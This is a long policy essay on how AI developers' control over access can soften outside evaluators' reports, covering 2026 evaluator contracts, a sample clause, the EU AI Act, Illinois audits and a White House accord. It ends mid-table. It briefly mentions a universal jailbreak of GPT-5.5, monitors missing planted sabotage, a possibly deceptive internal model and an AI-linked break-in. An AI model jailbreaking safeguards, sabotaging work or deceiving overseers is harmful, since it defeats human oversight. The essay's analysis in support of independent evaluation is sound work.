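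The argument continued two years later, when González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), in *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, agreed that corporations have too much power over access to data. But they rejected a charge that the project had let Meta control how researchers coded their variables, or that it was part of an effort to absolve the platforms. Their critics answered in *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* that academics who rely on a platform's own categories and classifiers make their findings harder to replicate, and cited the emergency changes as a reason to doubt the data. This criticism could hold even if no one softened a conclusion, because researchers can report honestly on misleading data.

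Meta did not plan to allow similar research on the 2024 election, according to the advocacy group Free Press. This is weak evidence of retaliation, since Meta had liked the first results enough to publicise them. But it does show that even successful researchers had little security, because Meta could end their access without breaking a promise.

### Why Disney and Nvidia backed down

The Los Angeles Times and Hardware Unboxed told the public almost immediately that they had lost access. METR's confidentiality rules would prevent its staff from doing the same. The academics' disputes with Meta were also private, and became known largely because the project had let Wagner watch and publish. An observer like Wagner could be useful in AI evaluations, where usually only the evaluator and the developer know about refused requests.

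Publicity was more damaging to Disney because other critics acted together. A newspaper that boycotted Disney's screenings would have lost readers to rivals that kept attending, but disqualifying its films from an award carried little risk for critics and did not stop anyone from reviewing them. The threat also had a clear condition and a deadline. The hardware reviewers had no awards to withhold, but the people watching their protests were Nvidia's customers. AI evaluators can rely less on a developer's customers, since relatively few of the people who use a model read reports about its risks, but they could agree to keep their names out of the developer's launch documents.

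Solidarity among evaluators can deter a developer from withdrawing access only if people might find out about the withdrawal. In the earlier invented example, a developer gained by withdrawing access if the public had less than a 20% chance of noticing. If other evaluators' protests doubled the damage from exposure, from $5 million to $10 million, that threshold would fall to 10%. A developer that expected to keep the withdrawal secret would still gain.

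Disney and Nvidia also had less power because reviewers could buy what they sold. According to SHOOTonline, the Times said it would review Disney's films once they opened to the public. Hardware Unboxed could buy a card or get one from another manufacturer. Lal and Franco estimated that its reviews and TechSpot's had led to thousands of purchases, worth far more to Nvidia than one free card. The free card mattered mainly because it came early, when buyers were deciding. A company can't prevent a review by someone who buys a ticket or a card, but the review may still be late, and a reviewer can't buy interviews with film stars. Testing an AI model after release has the same drawbacks.

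Academics cannot buy a copy of Facebook's algorithm, but they can test some effects of feed ranking independently. *Platform-independent experiments on social media* (Allen and Tucker, 2025) describes a study in which Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder the posts in people's feeds without the platform's cooperation. Making polarising posts more or less visible affected how users felt about supporters of the opposing party. The result does not contradict the Meta experiments, which changed the feed in other ways. Tucker, who had helped to lead the Meta project, presented the method as one possible way to avoid needing a platform's consent.

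Even researchers who collect their own data may hesitate to publish. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) suggests that those who also use a platform's official data service may fear losing it if they publish findings from data they gathered without permission. The paper also cites a lawsuit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which had used such data to report a rise in hate speech on Twitter after Elon Musk bought it. An evaluator is free of this pressure only if it never needs the company's cooperation. METR can test a public model without the developer's help, but it is in a similar position because it will probably want early access to the next one.

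### Withdrawals that nobody hears about

Disney and Nvidia both gave in within days, but their cases may not show how often retaliation works. They became famous because the companies stated their reasons, the victims had large audiences and other reviewers joined in. Lal and Franco say that many other outlets have had similar trouble, often because a company stopped replying to them. Those outlets had no email to show the public, and their readers may have noticed only that the reviews came later.

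Suppose companies cut off 100 reviewers, ten of them complain in public, and eight of those ten get their access back. The other 90 say nothing and stay shut out. Someone who searched the news would conclude that companies reversed 80% of withdrawals, when they had reversed 8%.

Reviewers who comply are even harder to detect. If Nvidia had given a channel a friendlier hint, the channel could have added more ray tracing to its next review and kept its free cards without viewers suspecting anything. The recorded cases therefore cannot show how often reviewers soften their verdicts because they depend on access.

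A broader survey of social media research found that many company ties stay hidden from readers. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 articles in Science, Nature, PNAS and related journals, using public records to find authors who had recently worked for, collaborated with or taken funding from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. About 49% of the articles had at least one such author, but readers could have learned of a tie from only 20% of the articles. Of the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie that the journal's rules seemed to require them to disclose.

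Industry ties were especially common in research on how people share misinformation, and rare in research on how the platforms themselves work. One would expect this pattern if companies preferred studies that drew attention to users' behaviour and away from their own products. However, Bak-Coleman and colleagues could not tell whether the ties had changed what researchers chose to study or companies had picked researchers whose interests already suited them. Past collaboration was the most common tie, followed by funding and then employment, but the 49% figure combines all three.

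Even these figures are probably too low. The same team checked the CVs of academics who had edited some of the articles and found that public records had captured only 14% of the years in which a company had funded those academics. Journals require authors to declare their funding, but no comparable rule requires reviewers to report that a company has stopped answering their emails.

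## Commitments that developers and evaluators can make

Disney and Nvidia restored access soon after people complained in public. An AI evaluator that has signed a confidentiality agreement may be unable to complain publicly, so it is safer for the developer to make its promises before either side knows what the evaluation will find. By the earlier calculation, a promise helps if it makes a harsh report less likely to end the relationship, reduces what the evaluator would lose if the relationship ended, or makes softening a report more harmful to the evaluator or easier to discover.

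### What developers can promise

A developer could promise an evaluator access for a fixed term, whatever the evaluator reports. A harsh report would then do much less to raise the risk of losing access during the term, and a long term would give the evaluator time to find other work before access ends. Only the developer is likely to need persuading. If the two publish the end date, outsiders can tell if access ends early. But the promise protects the evaluator less as that date approaches, because an evaluator with two months left will be thinking about renewal. Regular assessments would help a little, because readers would notice if a company that took part in one round was missing from the next. METR wants to repeat the exercise behind its *Frontier Risk Report* periodically instead of timing it to launches.

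When a developer gives up the right to approve publication, candour becomes more worthwhile for the evaluator because a harsh report will reach the public. The developer has to agree to this, but if it later went to court to stop a report, the attempt would be public, while private pressure would be much harder to see. The promise doesn't protect the evaluator's future access. A developer that dislikes a report may even be more tempted to withdraw access, since without a veto it has fewer other ways to respond. The promise therefore works best together with a fixed term of access.

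Most developers that give up a veto will still want to redact secrets, so they and their evaluators have to agree on what counts as a secret. In September 2026, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want a time limit on the redaction process so that developers can't delay a report by arguing over redactions. They would allow redactions only to protect important intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security and public safety.

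If the evaluator may disclose redactions, readers are more likely to notice that a report has become milder. It is still hard to show that a redaction broke the rules, because the evaluator cannot publish the missing passage, so someone else has to compare the two versions. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board could do this for Transluce's assessment of OpenAI, because Transluce will give it the complete findings. The committee is independent of the managers whose work Transluce is assessing, but it is still part of OpenAI's governance.

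A duty to announce and explain any withdrawal of an evaluator's access would give developers less reason to withdraw it. In the earlier example, the developer gained $2 million by dropping an evaluator and lost $1 million in findings and credibility, plus another $5 million if the public noticed. Withdrawal was profitable when the chance of notice was 10%. If an announcement makes notice certain, the losses total $6 million and exceed the gain. But a developer can announce a respectable reason, such as a security review, and withdrawal would be profitable again if that excuse cut the public damage from $5 million to less than $1 million. Evaluators such as METR would also have to relax their confidentiality rules.

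An outside arbitrator could examine the developer's excuse. The developer and the evaluator would need to agree in advance on someone they both trusted with secrets. They would also need a quick decision, since a ruling after the launch comes too late for that model. If the arbitrator publishes each decision, outsiders can see whether the developer obeys it. A resentful developer could still make the work unpleasant, because an arbitrator can count days of testing but can hardly order an engineer to be helpful.

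If a developer gives several evaluators equal access, it gains less by dropping one, because the others may well find the same problem. One evaluator is also more likely to contradict another's softened report. All the evaluators have to accept the arrangement, since they will compete for the developer's staff time and computing capacity. Publishing the number of testing days and tokens each evaluator receives would reveal unequal treatment. The developer would still decide which evaluators to include, and could give all of them very little access.

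Evaluators outside the group have long needed developers to invite them. In a comment on *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, someone from SecureBio wrote that the organization would like to test models for biological risks before release, but that without a government mandate, each developer decided whether to allow it. SecureBio has since become one of Anthropic's evaluators.

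Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, relays a report that negotiators had considered banning embedded evaluators from working at two laboratories at once, because the companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to rivals. The fear is reasonable, but a ban would make an evaluator more dependent on its one developer, since it would have no other early access to fall back on. It would be safer to bar individual staff from moving between developers for a time and let the organisation work with several.

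### What evaluators can do themselves

An evaluator can refuse to work under terms it is not allowed to publish. Apollo Research says that an essential part of its pilot with OpenAI is OpenAI's agreement that Apollo may explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce has promised more detail, and will report what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. A developer that refuses an awkward request must then expect readers to learn of it. If a developer considers the terms confidential, as OpenAI did in its published clauses of 2025, the evaluator needs its consent to publish them. Readers can easily tell when an evaluator has broken a promise to list its requests and the developer's responses, because the list will be missing from its report. However, publishing refusals does not oblige the developer to accept the next request.

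Evaluators can also decide before testing what they will report. An evaluator could write a plan that lists the tests, the results that would count as alarming and the questions the report will answer, and then publish it, or leave it with a lawyer if it contains secrets. If a listed test is missing from the report, the evaluator will have to explain why. This makes it more likely that people will find out if the evaluator softens its report, and the evaluator needs little help from the developer to make such a plan. But a plan cannot list unexpected findings, which may be the ones a developer most wants to keep quiet.

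Cotra would give such surprises a large role. She thinks outside investigators should work like scientists, forming new hypotheses and looking for creative ways to test them, instead of only verifying a company's claims. She adds that publishing the evidence lets other scientists judge the evaluators and makes it much harder for a company to get away with hiring "overly-friendly" ones. METR tried to do this in its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, publishing an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code.

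An evaluator that pays for its own tokens removes one thing that a developer can take away. It can usually make this change on its own, and its accounts will show whether it did. The effect may be modest. In the earlier example, the unpaid evaluator valued a developer's access and visibility at $3 million a year. Suppose that free tokens make up $600,000 of this. If the evaluator pays for them, the expected cost of candour falls from $1.2 million to $960,000, still slightly more than the $900,000 expected cost of softening. Candour would become the less expensive choice only if the evaluator's payment were combined with another change, such as a longer notice period.

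METR raised about $71 million in commitments in 2026, so it could probably pay for some of its tokens. The case for paying is strongest for the tokens it uses in general research. Anthropic itself maintains that evaluators should not be financially or operationally dependent on the company they evaluate. Paying would reduce METR's financial dependence on Anthropic but not its operational dependence, because METR would still need Anthropic's consent to use unreleased Claude models.

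Evaluators could impose the largest loss on a developer by agreeing to act together if it excludes one of them for an honest report. They might refuse to test its next model or keep their names out of its launch documents, as the film critics withheld their awards from Disney. In the earlier example, dropping one evaluator cost the developer $1 million in findings and credibility even if the public never noticed. If the other evaluators left too and that cost rose to $3 million, it would exceed the $2 million gain from withdrawing access, even if the developer did so in secret. Evaluators' confidentiality agreements would have to let them tell one another about an exclusion. The evaluators would also need legal advice, because competition law restricts some joint boycotts.

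Such an agreement would be hard to keep. An evaluator that kept working with the developer might get the departing evaluators' access and their place in the system card. Outsiders would see its name there and could criticize it, but a small evaluator that needed the work might accept that. A boycott could also leave a dangerous model with no outside testing, which is a lot to risk over one evaluator's access. Evaluators could respond more mildly by refusing publicity, which would let the testing continue. The signatories of the September letter want developers to shield evaluators from retaliation, but they did not pledge to do anything themselves if a developer retaliates.

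### The terms of autumn 2026

Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI both promised evaluators employee-like access in September 2026. Amodei wanted evaluators to be free to publish their main conclusions unedited, and OpenAI took a similar position within days. Two people told Reuters that, in private, both companies wanted strict control over publication until at least October 5. By October 8 Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed, and a week later it announced its terms. The public promises may have helped the evaluators, who could cite them in the negotiations, but nobody has published an account of why Anthropic changed its position.

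The table compares three of the resulting arrangements.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | "Ongoing", with no minimum term in Amodei's pledge | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Close to an employee's, for six staff | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring records and staff | A handful of models, selected internal tests and past transcripts |
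| Developer's power over the report | Narrow redactions, no veto | Redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Redactions; no published results on models that stay internal |
| What the evaluator may disclose | Whether Anthropic made redactions and whether findings depended on them | How redactions affected its conclusions | Which requests OpenAI declined, and whether its restrictions affected the conclusions |

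Anthropic's terms for METR are the strongest of the three on publication. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) opens with the fact that Anthropic could not block the team's reports. METR had published its principles for risk assessments on October 14, the day before Anthropic's announcement, and cites them as the basis of its right to disclose redactions. A published policy helps an evaluator bargain because both sides know that readers will notice an exception. However, METR's policy binds only METR, and a developer that dislikes it can look for an evaluator without one.

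Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that it reviews and approves new firms' reports while they learn how its models work. Anthropic therefore has the most control over the evaluators whose reputations give them the least bargaining power. It could correct errors and redact secrets without a veto, even though new firms are more likely to misread a result or reveal a secret by accident.

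The consulting firm Accenture also depends on Anthropic for fees. Anthropic pays for evaluation work led by Accenture's AI business, Faculty. Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). That much money could build a serious team, but it also gives Accenture a strong commercial reason to keep Anthropic happy.

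OpenAI's terms are more limited than what Altman promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that the evaluators had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work existed yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators and considered their projects valuable, but agreed that OpenAI had not done what Altman promised.

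Reasonable-looking rules about Apollo's contact with OpenAI staff can keep bad news from readers. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo may publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer wants to tell Apollo that a manager switched off a monitor to save time. Apollo would first have to involve OpenAI, which could then decline to confirm the story. Apollo may tell readers that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions, which is a useful safeguard. But an engineer who knows that Apollo must involve OpenAI may never come forward.

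Transluce controls the text of its report but is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI keeps for internal use. It has access to at least one such model. If that model turned out to be deceptive, Transluce could tell OpenAI's executives and the board committee but not the public. OpenAI can also ask its embedded evaluators to delay publication.

On dispute resolution, however, Transluce has the clearest published terms of the three. It can take a disagreement over access or redactions from its contact at OpenAI to the executives and then to the board committee, or go directly to the committee. This protects Transluce if it offends a single manager, but protects it less if OpenAI as a whole would rather not have it back.

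Neither developer has publicly promised to keep an evaluator after a harsh report. A month before the October terms, Gyges complained that Anthropic can revoke METR's access at its own discretion, and giving up the veto does not resolve that complaint. OpenAI's short pilots will end on their own. Transluce and OpenAI intend to begin a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027 but have not settled the details. Transluce's six-week pilot ends in mid-January, so it may well be writing its first report while negotiating the second assessment. METR is in a similar position. OpenAI has agreed only preliminarily to a further test of its monitoring, so it could reconsider after METR's first assessment, which covers misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

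### What the proposed standards leave out

The AI Evaluator Forum, whose members are evaluators, has also written AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot. If many evaluators did the same, readers could compare their terms, and a new evaluator could ask for the standard conditions without seeming difficult.

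Bak-Coleman (2026), who led the survey of industry ties in social media research, argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1 cannot deal with how the prospect of future access influences a current evaluation. The standard checks for some kinds of employment but misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. Bak-Coleman gives the hypothetical example of Andy, an evaluator who left an AI company he had founded with his sister. While he is evaluating the company, she offers him a job at four times his salary. Andy fears that he would lose both the job and his next invitation if his report were unenthusiastic, so he writes a favourable one.

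METR's *Frontier Risk Report* supports the story's point about future access, though the story is a caricature. The Forum lists the report as an early use of AEF-1. Yet in producing it, METR allowed silent exits, avoided comparing companies and set a high bar for contesting redactions, all partly to protect its working relationships. An evaluator can evidently adopt the standard and still make concessions to companies whose help it will need again.

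In the Forum's September letter, signatories call for evaluators to have the same access as a developer's highly privileged employees and direct contact with its board. They also want evaluators protected from retaliation over unflattering conclusions, but the two protections they name are against lawsuits and loss of funding. An evaluator such as METR, which takes no money from developers, has more to fear from not being invited back, and the letter includes no specific promise of renewed access.

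*OpenAI Outlines Playbook for Third-Party AI Model Evaluations* (Ellis, 2026) describes OpenAI's May 2026 guidance as a response to the need for standard practices in testing models that carry out long tasks. The guidance mostly addresses that need rather than developers' leverage over evaluators, but better tests could reduce this leverage indirectly. Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, argues that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). An evaluator has more reason to report a result accurately if another evaluator can repeat the test after the model's release.

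### How guarantees and embedding could backfire

A developer that cannot withdraw access may offer less of it. It might let METR explore its internal systems if the developer can end the visit at any time, but agree to share only a few models and a short list of documents if the commitment lasts two years. OpenAI's programme became narrower between Altman's promise and the signed agreements, which is consistent with this concern, though security concerns and the lack of standards could also explain the change.

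Readers might not be better off with the guarantee. Suppose one evaluator writes freely about a public model, while another sees four companies' internal agents and holds back a few awkward details. The second can still publish the more important warning, as METR did in May 2026. A reasonable compromise would guarantee modest access, such as 20 business days with every new model, and leave deeper access voluntary. The developer would keep some leverage through the voluntary access, but the evaluator could count on testing the next model.

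Embedding evaluators at a developer raises a different problem, because contracts do little to address the friendships that may form. An embedded evaluator's staff may eat lunch for months with the people whose work they are judging. Xu's findings about financial journalists suggest that such relationships can lead people to write more kindly even when they don't fear losing anything. Some evaluators will also come to see the developer as a future employer. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods, which could reduce the risk. An evaluator could also rotate its staff, but each replacement would have to learn how the company works.

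A developer can offer much more than a job. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire now studies the inner workings of OpenAI's models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Turning down so much money is good evidence of independence, but no clause about access would remove the influence of a possible second offer.

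These are reasons to be careful about embedding evaluators, but keeping them outside limits what they can detect. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the developer's monitoring and procedures, which outsiders cannot examine by prompting a model. A developer could reduce the social risk of embedding by having some evaluators work inside and others outside, and letting both publish on the same questions. If the insiders' findings were consistently milder and they could not point to evidence that explained the difference, readers would have reason to suspect that their relationship with the developer had influenced them.

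### A sample clause and a harsh report

Suppose a developer and an unpaid evaluator sign a contract that begins on January 1, 2027. An attached list promises the evaluator 20 business days with each new model before launch, the model's raw reasoning and ten billion tokens a year. The clause on renewal and withdrawal could read:

1. The developer will provide the listed access until December 31, 2028. Each January 1, starting in 2028, that date moves one year later unless the developer has already given notice that it will not renew.
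2. The developer may decline to renew for any reason except what the evaluator found or published. It must give its reason in writing, and the evaluator may publish the notice and the reason.
3. The developer may suspend access immediately over a leak or a serious breach of security. An arbitrator whom both sides named in advance will decide within 30 days whether to restore access, and will publish the decision.
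4. Once the developer has given notice, it may not offer to take the notice back until the evaluator has published its remaining reports.

In June 2027 the evaluator reports that the developer's monitoring missed 40 of 100 planted sabotage attempts, and that nobody should rely on it for the next model. This angers the developer's managers, but if they simply cut off access, they break the contract, and the evaluator can take the developer to the arbitrator.

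They could instead give notice on July 1 and say that they are reorganising their safety work. The evaluator publishes the notice and keeps its access for another 18 months. In the earlier example, it expected to need two years to replace what it had lost, so if it starts looking at once, it will go without for only six months. The expected cost of candour then falls from $1.2 million to $300,000. With the shortest notice, given on December 31, it has a year to prepare, and the cost is $600,000. Both figures are below the $900,000 expected cost of softening. This assumes that the evaluator can find a substitute, such as work with other developers, and that the chance of losing access stays at 20%.

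The evaluator may suspect that the reorganisation is an excuse. The arbitrator can ask for internal messages and check whether the developer renewed its other evaluators' contracts that month. If it renewed the other four and dropped only the evaluator that had embarrassed it, the excuse looks weak. If it dropped all five, the arbitrator will probably have to accept the developer's explanation. Motives are hard to prove, so the long notice period protects the evaluator more reliably than the ban on retaliation.

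The fourth line prevents a subtler kind of pressure. Without it, a manager could hint in autumn 2027 that the developer might reconsider if the next report were more balanced, and the evaluator would have the same reason to soften its findings as before. The line leaves an evaluator that has received notice with much less to gain from pleasing the developer, which also gives the developer another reason not to give notice in anger.

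Suspension is the weakest part of the clause. Suppose the developer plans a launch for August 5 and suspends the evaluator on July 20 because a researcher took a transcript home. On August 19 the arbitrator rules that the breach was minor and restores access, but by then the model has been public for two weeks. Extending the contract by the lost days would not make up for the missed pre-launch testing. A better remedy would require the developer to mention the suspension in its launch documents, so that it could not take credit for outside testing without disclosing that it had suspended the tester.

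The contract also covers only the kinds of access that the two sides thought to list. If METR had signed a similar contract with Anthropic in June 2026, it would probably not have included the employee-like access that Anthropic gave METR in October. A developer can therefore comply fully with an old contract and still offer its newest form of access to a more agreeable evaluator instead.

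## Access required by law

A contract like this protects an evaluator only if the developer signs it. A law can require access from every developer, including those that would never offer it, but few laws do so yet. Even governments have mostly relied on developers' permission to test unreleased models.

### Government institutes without a legal right

A developer pays no fee to Britain's AI Security Institute or the American CAISI, but it can put pressure on them by withholding a model, or the version of it that matters. In April 2026 the British institute judged OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the most capable model in the world at individual cyberattack tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI was releasing the model to the public and relying on safeguards to block dangerous requests. The institute's experts took six hours to find a universal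 jailbreak, a technique that gets past the safeguards on a wide range of requests.

OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed this. The institute could not properly test the final safeguards, and OpenAI released the model anyway. Transformer objected that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe, and that OpenAI did not have to listen to the institute. With a right of access, the institute could have insisted on testing the final safeguards. It would have needed a further power to delay the launch until the safeguards passed.

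Like METR, the institute could test only as far as its access allowed. OpenAI may not have refused the test, since a rushed schedule or a technical fault would have had the same result. The jailbreak still made the news, despite the institute's dependence on OpenAI.

Anthropic was meanwhile deciding which governments could use Mythos, a model it had not released to the public. It had given access only to American organisations and the British institute, and this worried central banks and intelligence agencies in other countries. Even within the US government, the National Security Agency was reportedly using the model while CISA, which defends civilian networks, reportedly had no access.

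The American government has since made more testing agreements, but they remain voluntary. In May it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). In early August it reviewed a testing framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) explains that companies may submit advanced models up to 30 days before release. If 30 days is only an upper limit, a company could submit a model two days before launch and still comply. Outsiders would have trouble checking, because the government has not published the rules (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026).

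The United States briefly required AI companies to share the results of their safety tests with the government. President Biden imposed the rule by executive order in 2023, and President Trump revoked it on returning to office, as the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) recounts. An act of Congress would have been much harder to cancel.

Governments still have more leverage than METR when they ask for access, because they buy AI services and can pass stricter laws if developers refuse. This makes refusing riskier for a developer, but a government institute still does not know how many days it will get with the next model.

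### What the European Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission a much stronger position. Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate risks that could affect the whole Union or, if the information it has already gathered is insufficient, to check whether the developer is obeying the Act. The Commission can request access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

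A developer that intentionally or negligently fails to give access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. In the earlier example, a developer gained $2 million by dropping an awkward evaluator. Refusing the Commission access for the same gain would be a bad bargain, since even a 1% chance of the maximum fine has an expected cost of €6 million.

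The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets the detailed rules. The Commission can request access to everything the developer's employees can use, including the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and the servers it runs on. It can set a minimum speed and capacity for the connection, which would prevent the kind of traffic cap testers described to Axios. It can also make the developer switch off logging so that its staff cannot watch what the evaluators are trying.

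The Commission, not the developer, chooses the experts. It can recruit them through an open call, take them from a standing list or the Act's scientific panel, or hire them through public procurement. It presumably pays them too, though the rules on access and appointment do not cover fees. A developer may object to an expert in writing, but the Commission decides whether the objection is sound.

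When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it must consider any owners, managers, staff or resources the expert shares with a developer, and any contracts between them over at least the previous 12 months. These criteria could count against evaluators that take no fee. METR, for example, has worked under a non-disclosure agreement with OpenAI, which the Commission might regard as a contract, and uses free tokens, which it might regard as a shared resource. Such ties do not automatically exclude an expert, but if the Commission treated them strictly, it would lose many of the people who know the newest models best.

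The Commission can also act on what it finds. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the developer appears to have broken the Act, the Commission can keep a model off the European market even before opening formal proceedings. The British institute had no power to keep GPT-5.5 off the market.

However, only the Commission and the experts it appoints have this right of access, so METR cannot use it to test OpenAI's next model unless the Commission appoints METR to do so. The Act also does not guarantee an official test before every launch, because the AI Office must first decide to open an evaluation. The Commission has had these enforcement powers only since August 2026, and nobody yet knows how readily it will use them.

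The experts must also keep developers' secrets, and the regulation gives them no right to publish their own reports. The Commission will largely decide how much of an expert's findings to release, even if they are alarming. The public could therefore learn less from an expert with full legal access than it learned from METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic.

### The European code of practice

The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), also the source of the 20-business-day figure, covers regular outside testing before a launch. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as voluntary guidance on how to comply with the Act. Developers that sign it agree to have qualified outside evaluators test models that may pose the most serious risks. They must give these evaluators adequate access, information, time and computing power. Where appropriate, this access includes the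 model's internal computations, its raw reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards.

The developer appoints these evaluators, and the code doesn't specify who pays them. A developer can skip outside tests if the new model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It can also skip them if it searches early, for instance with a public call lasting 20 business days, and still fails to appoint anyone qualified. If a developer's contract included a veto over publication, every qualified evaluator might decline. The developer could then claim the second exemption and launch without outside tests, though it would have to account for the extra uncertainty when it assessed the risk.

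Evaluators have more protection once the model is on the market. The developer must give enough of them free access to the public model, its reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards, and must publish its selection criteria. It may not retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators that follow certain rules, whatever they publish. It also may not normally delay publication of a finding for more than 30 business days after learning of it.

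This is a stronger written promise than OpenAI or Anthropic has made to its embedded evaluators, but it offers the least protection for early access, which evaluators depend on most. The ban on retaliation is in the part of the code about released models. It plainly rules out suing an evaluator or blocking its account, but a developer that quietly leaves the evaluator out of its next launch could say it has done neither.

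Another provision could help the AI Office notice such a case. Developers have to report what access and resources they gave outside evaluators, or have the evaluators report this directly. If an evaluator had 20 days with one model, criticised it and got five days with the next, the AI Office could ask why. The code does not require anyone to publish these figures, so researchers may never see them.

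The Commission cannot fine a developer for breaking the code alone. But it can fine a developer for breaking the Act, and it must take the developer's commitments under the code into account when setting the fine.

### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois is the only American state to require outside audits of AI developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires them. From January 1, 2028, large developers must hire an independent third party each year to check whether they comply with the law. The audit centres on the developer's safety framework, a public document on how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have technical expertise in AI safety, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). If Cotra is right that the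 study of AI risk has no settled methods, it is unclear which standards would count as generally accepted.

The law firm Wilson Sonsini explains that the auditor has a legal right to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published. This right would have helped METR, which could see the redacted passages in some of Anthropic's reports only with Anthropic's permission. The law also requires publication of a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, and state officials receive them too, according to Carahsoft's *IL AI Safety Measures Act*. A developer therefore cannot veto the publication of an unfavorable audit, although redactions could still weaken it.

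An auditor with a legal right to see a developer's materials may not have a right to test its models. If the developer's framework promises an annual test of its internal monitoring, the auditor can confirm that the test took place and read the results. To find out whether the monitoring would catch a determined AI agent, the auditor might have to attack the system, as METR's researcher did at Anthropic. A developer whose framework makes only modest commitments could also pass every audit while running dangerous models.

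The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, a summary written before the governor signed the bill, lists two safeguards: the auditor cannot have any other financial interest in the developer, and its payment cannot depend on the result. These safeguards, like Apollo Research's similar rules, do not stop a developer from changing auditors.

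Requiring access by law may change little. Suppose the unpaid evaluator in the earlier calculation becomes a developer's Illinois auditor. It earns $2 million a year after costs and values the access and visibility that come with the job at another $1 million a year. A harsh audit adds 20 percentage points to the chance that the developer replaces it, and finding an equivalent client would take two years. The expected cost of a harsh audit is then 20% × $3 million × 2, or $1.2 million, the same as when the evaluator took no fee and relied on voluntary access.

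However, the law may make softening riskier. State officials will receive the audit, and the law has rules on keeping audit results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). If this raised the chance of discovery from 10% to 20%, the expected cost of softening would rise from $900,000 to $1.3 million, making candour slightly cheaper than softening.

### The White House deadline

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have promised to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, a year before the Illinois rule takes effect. All six signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described as voluntary. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, also notes that the pledges are voluntary and adds that the auditors have no date by which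 to finish. A company could therefore meet the deadline by signing a contract on December 31, 2026, even if it received the first report in 2028. The White House's list of deadlines also sets no minimum access for the auditor.

The Accord may still matter at companies that have had little outside scrutiny. SpaceX now owns xAI, which has launched a model without commissioning outside tests of its dangerous capabilities. The deadline could also briefly give auditors more leverage, because several companies may be looking for one at the same time and there are few available. An auditor that asks for the right to disclose redactions is more likely to get it in December than in a month when demand is lower.

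The table compares the arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Access the developer must give | Cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British and American institutes | The government | Taxpayers | Only what it has agreed to | Worse relations with the government |
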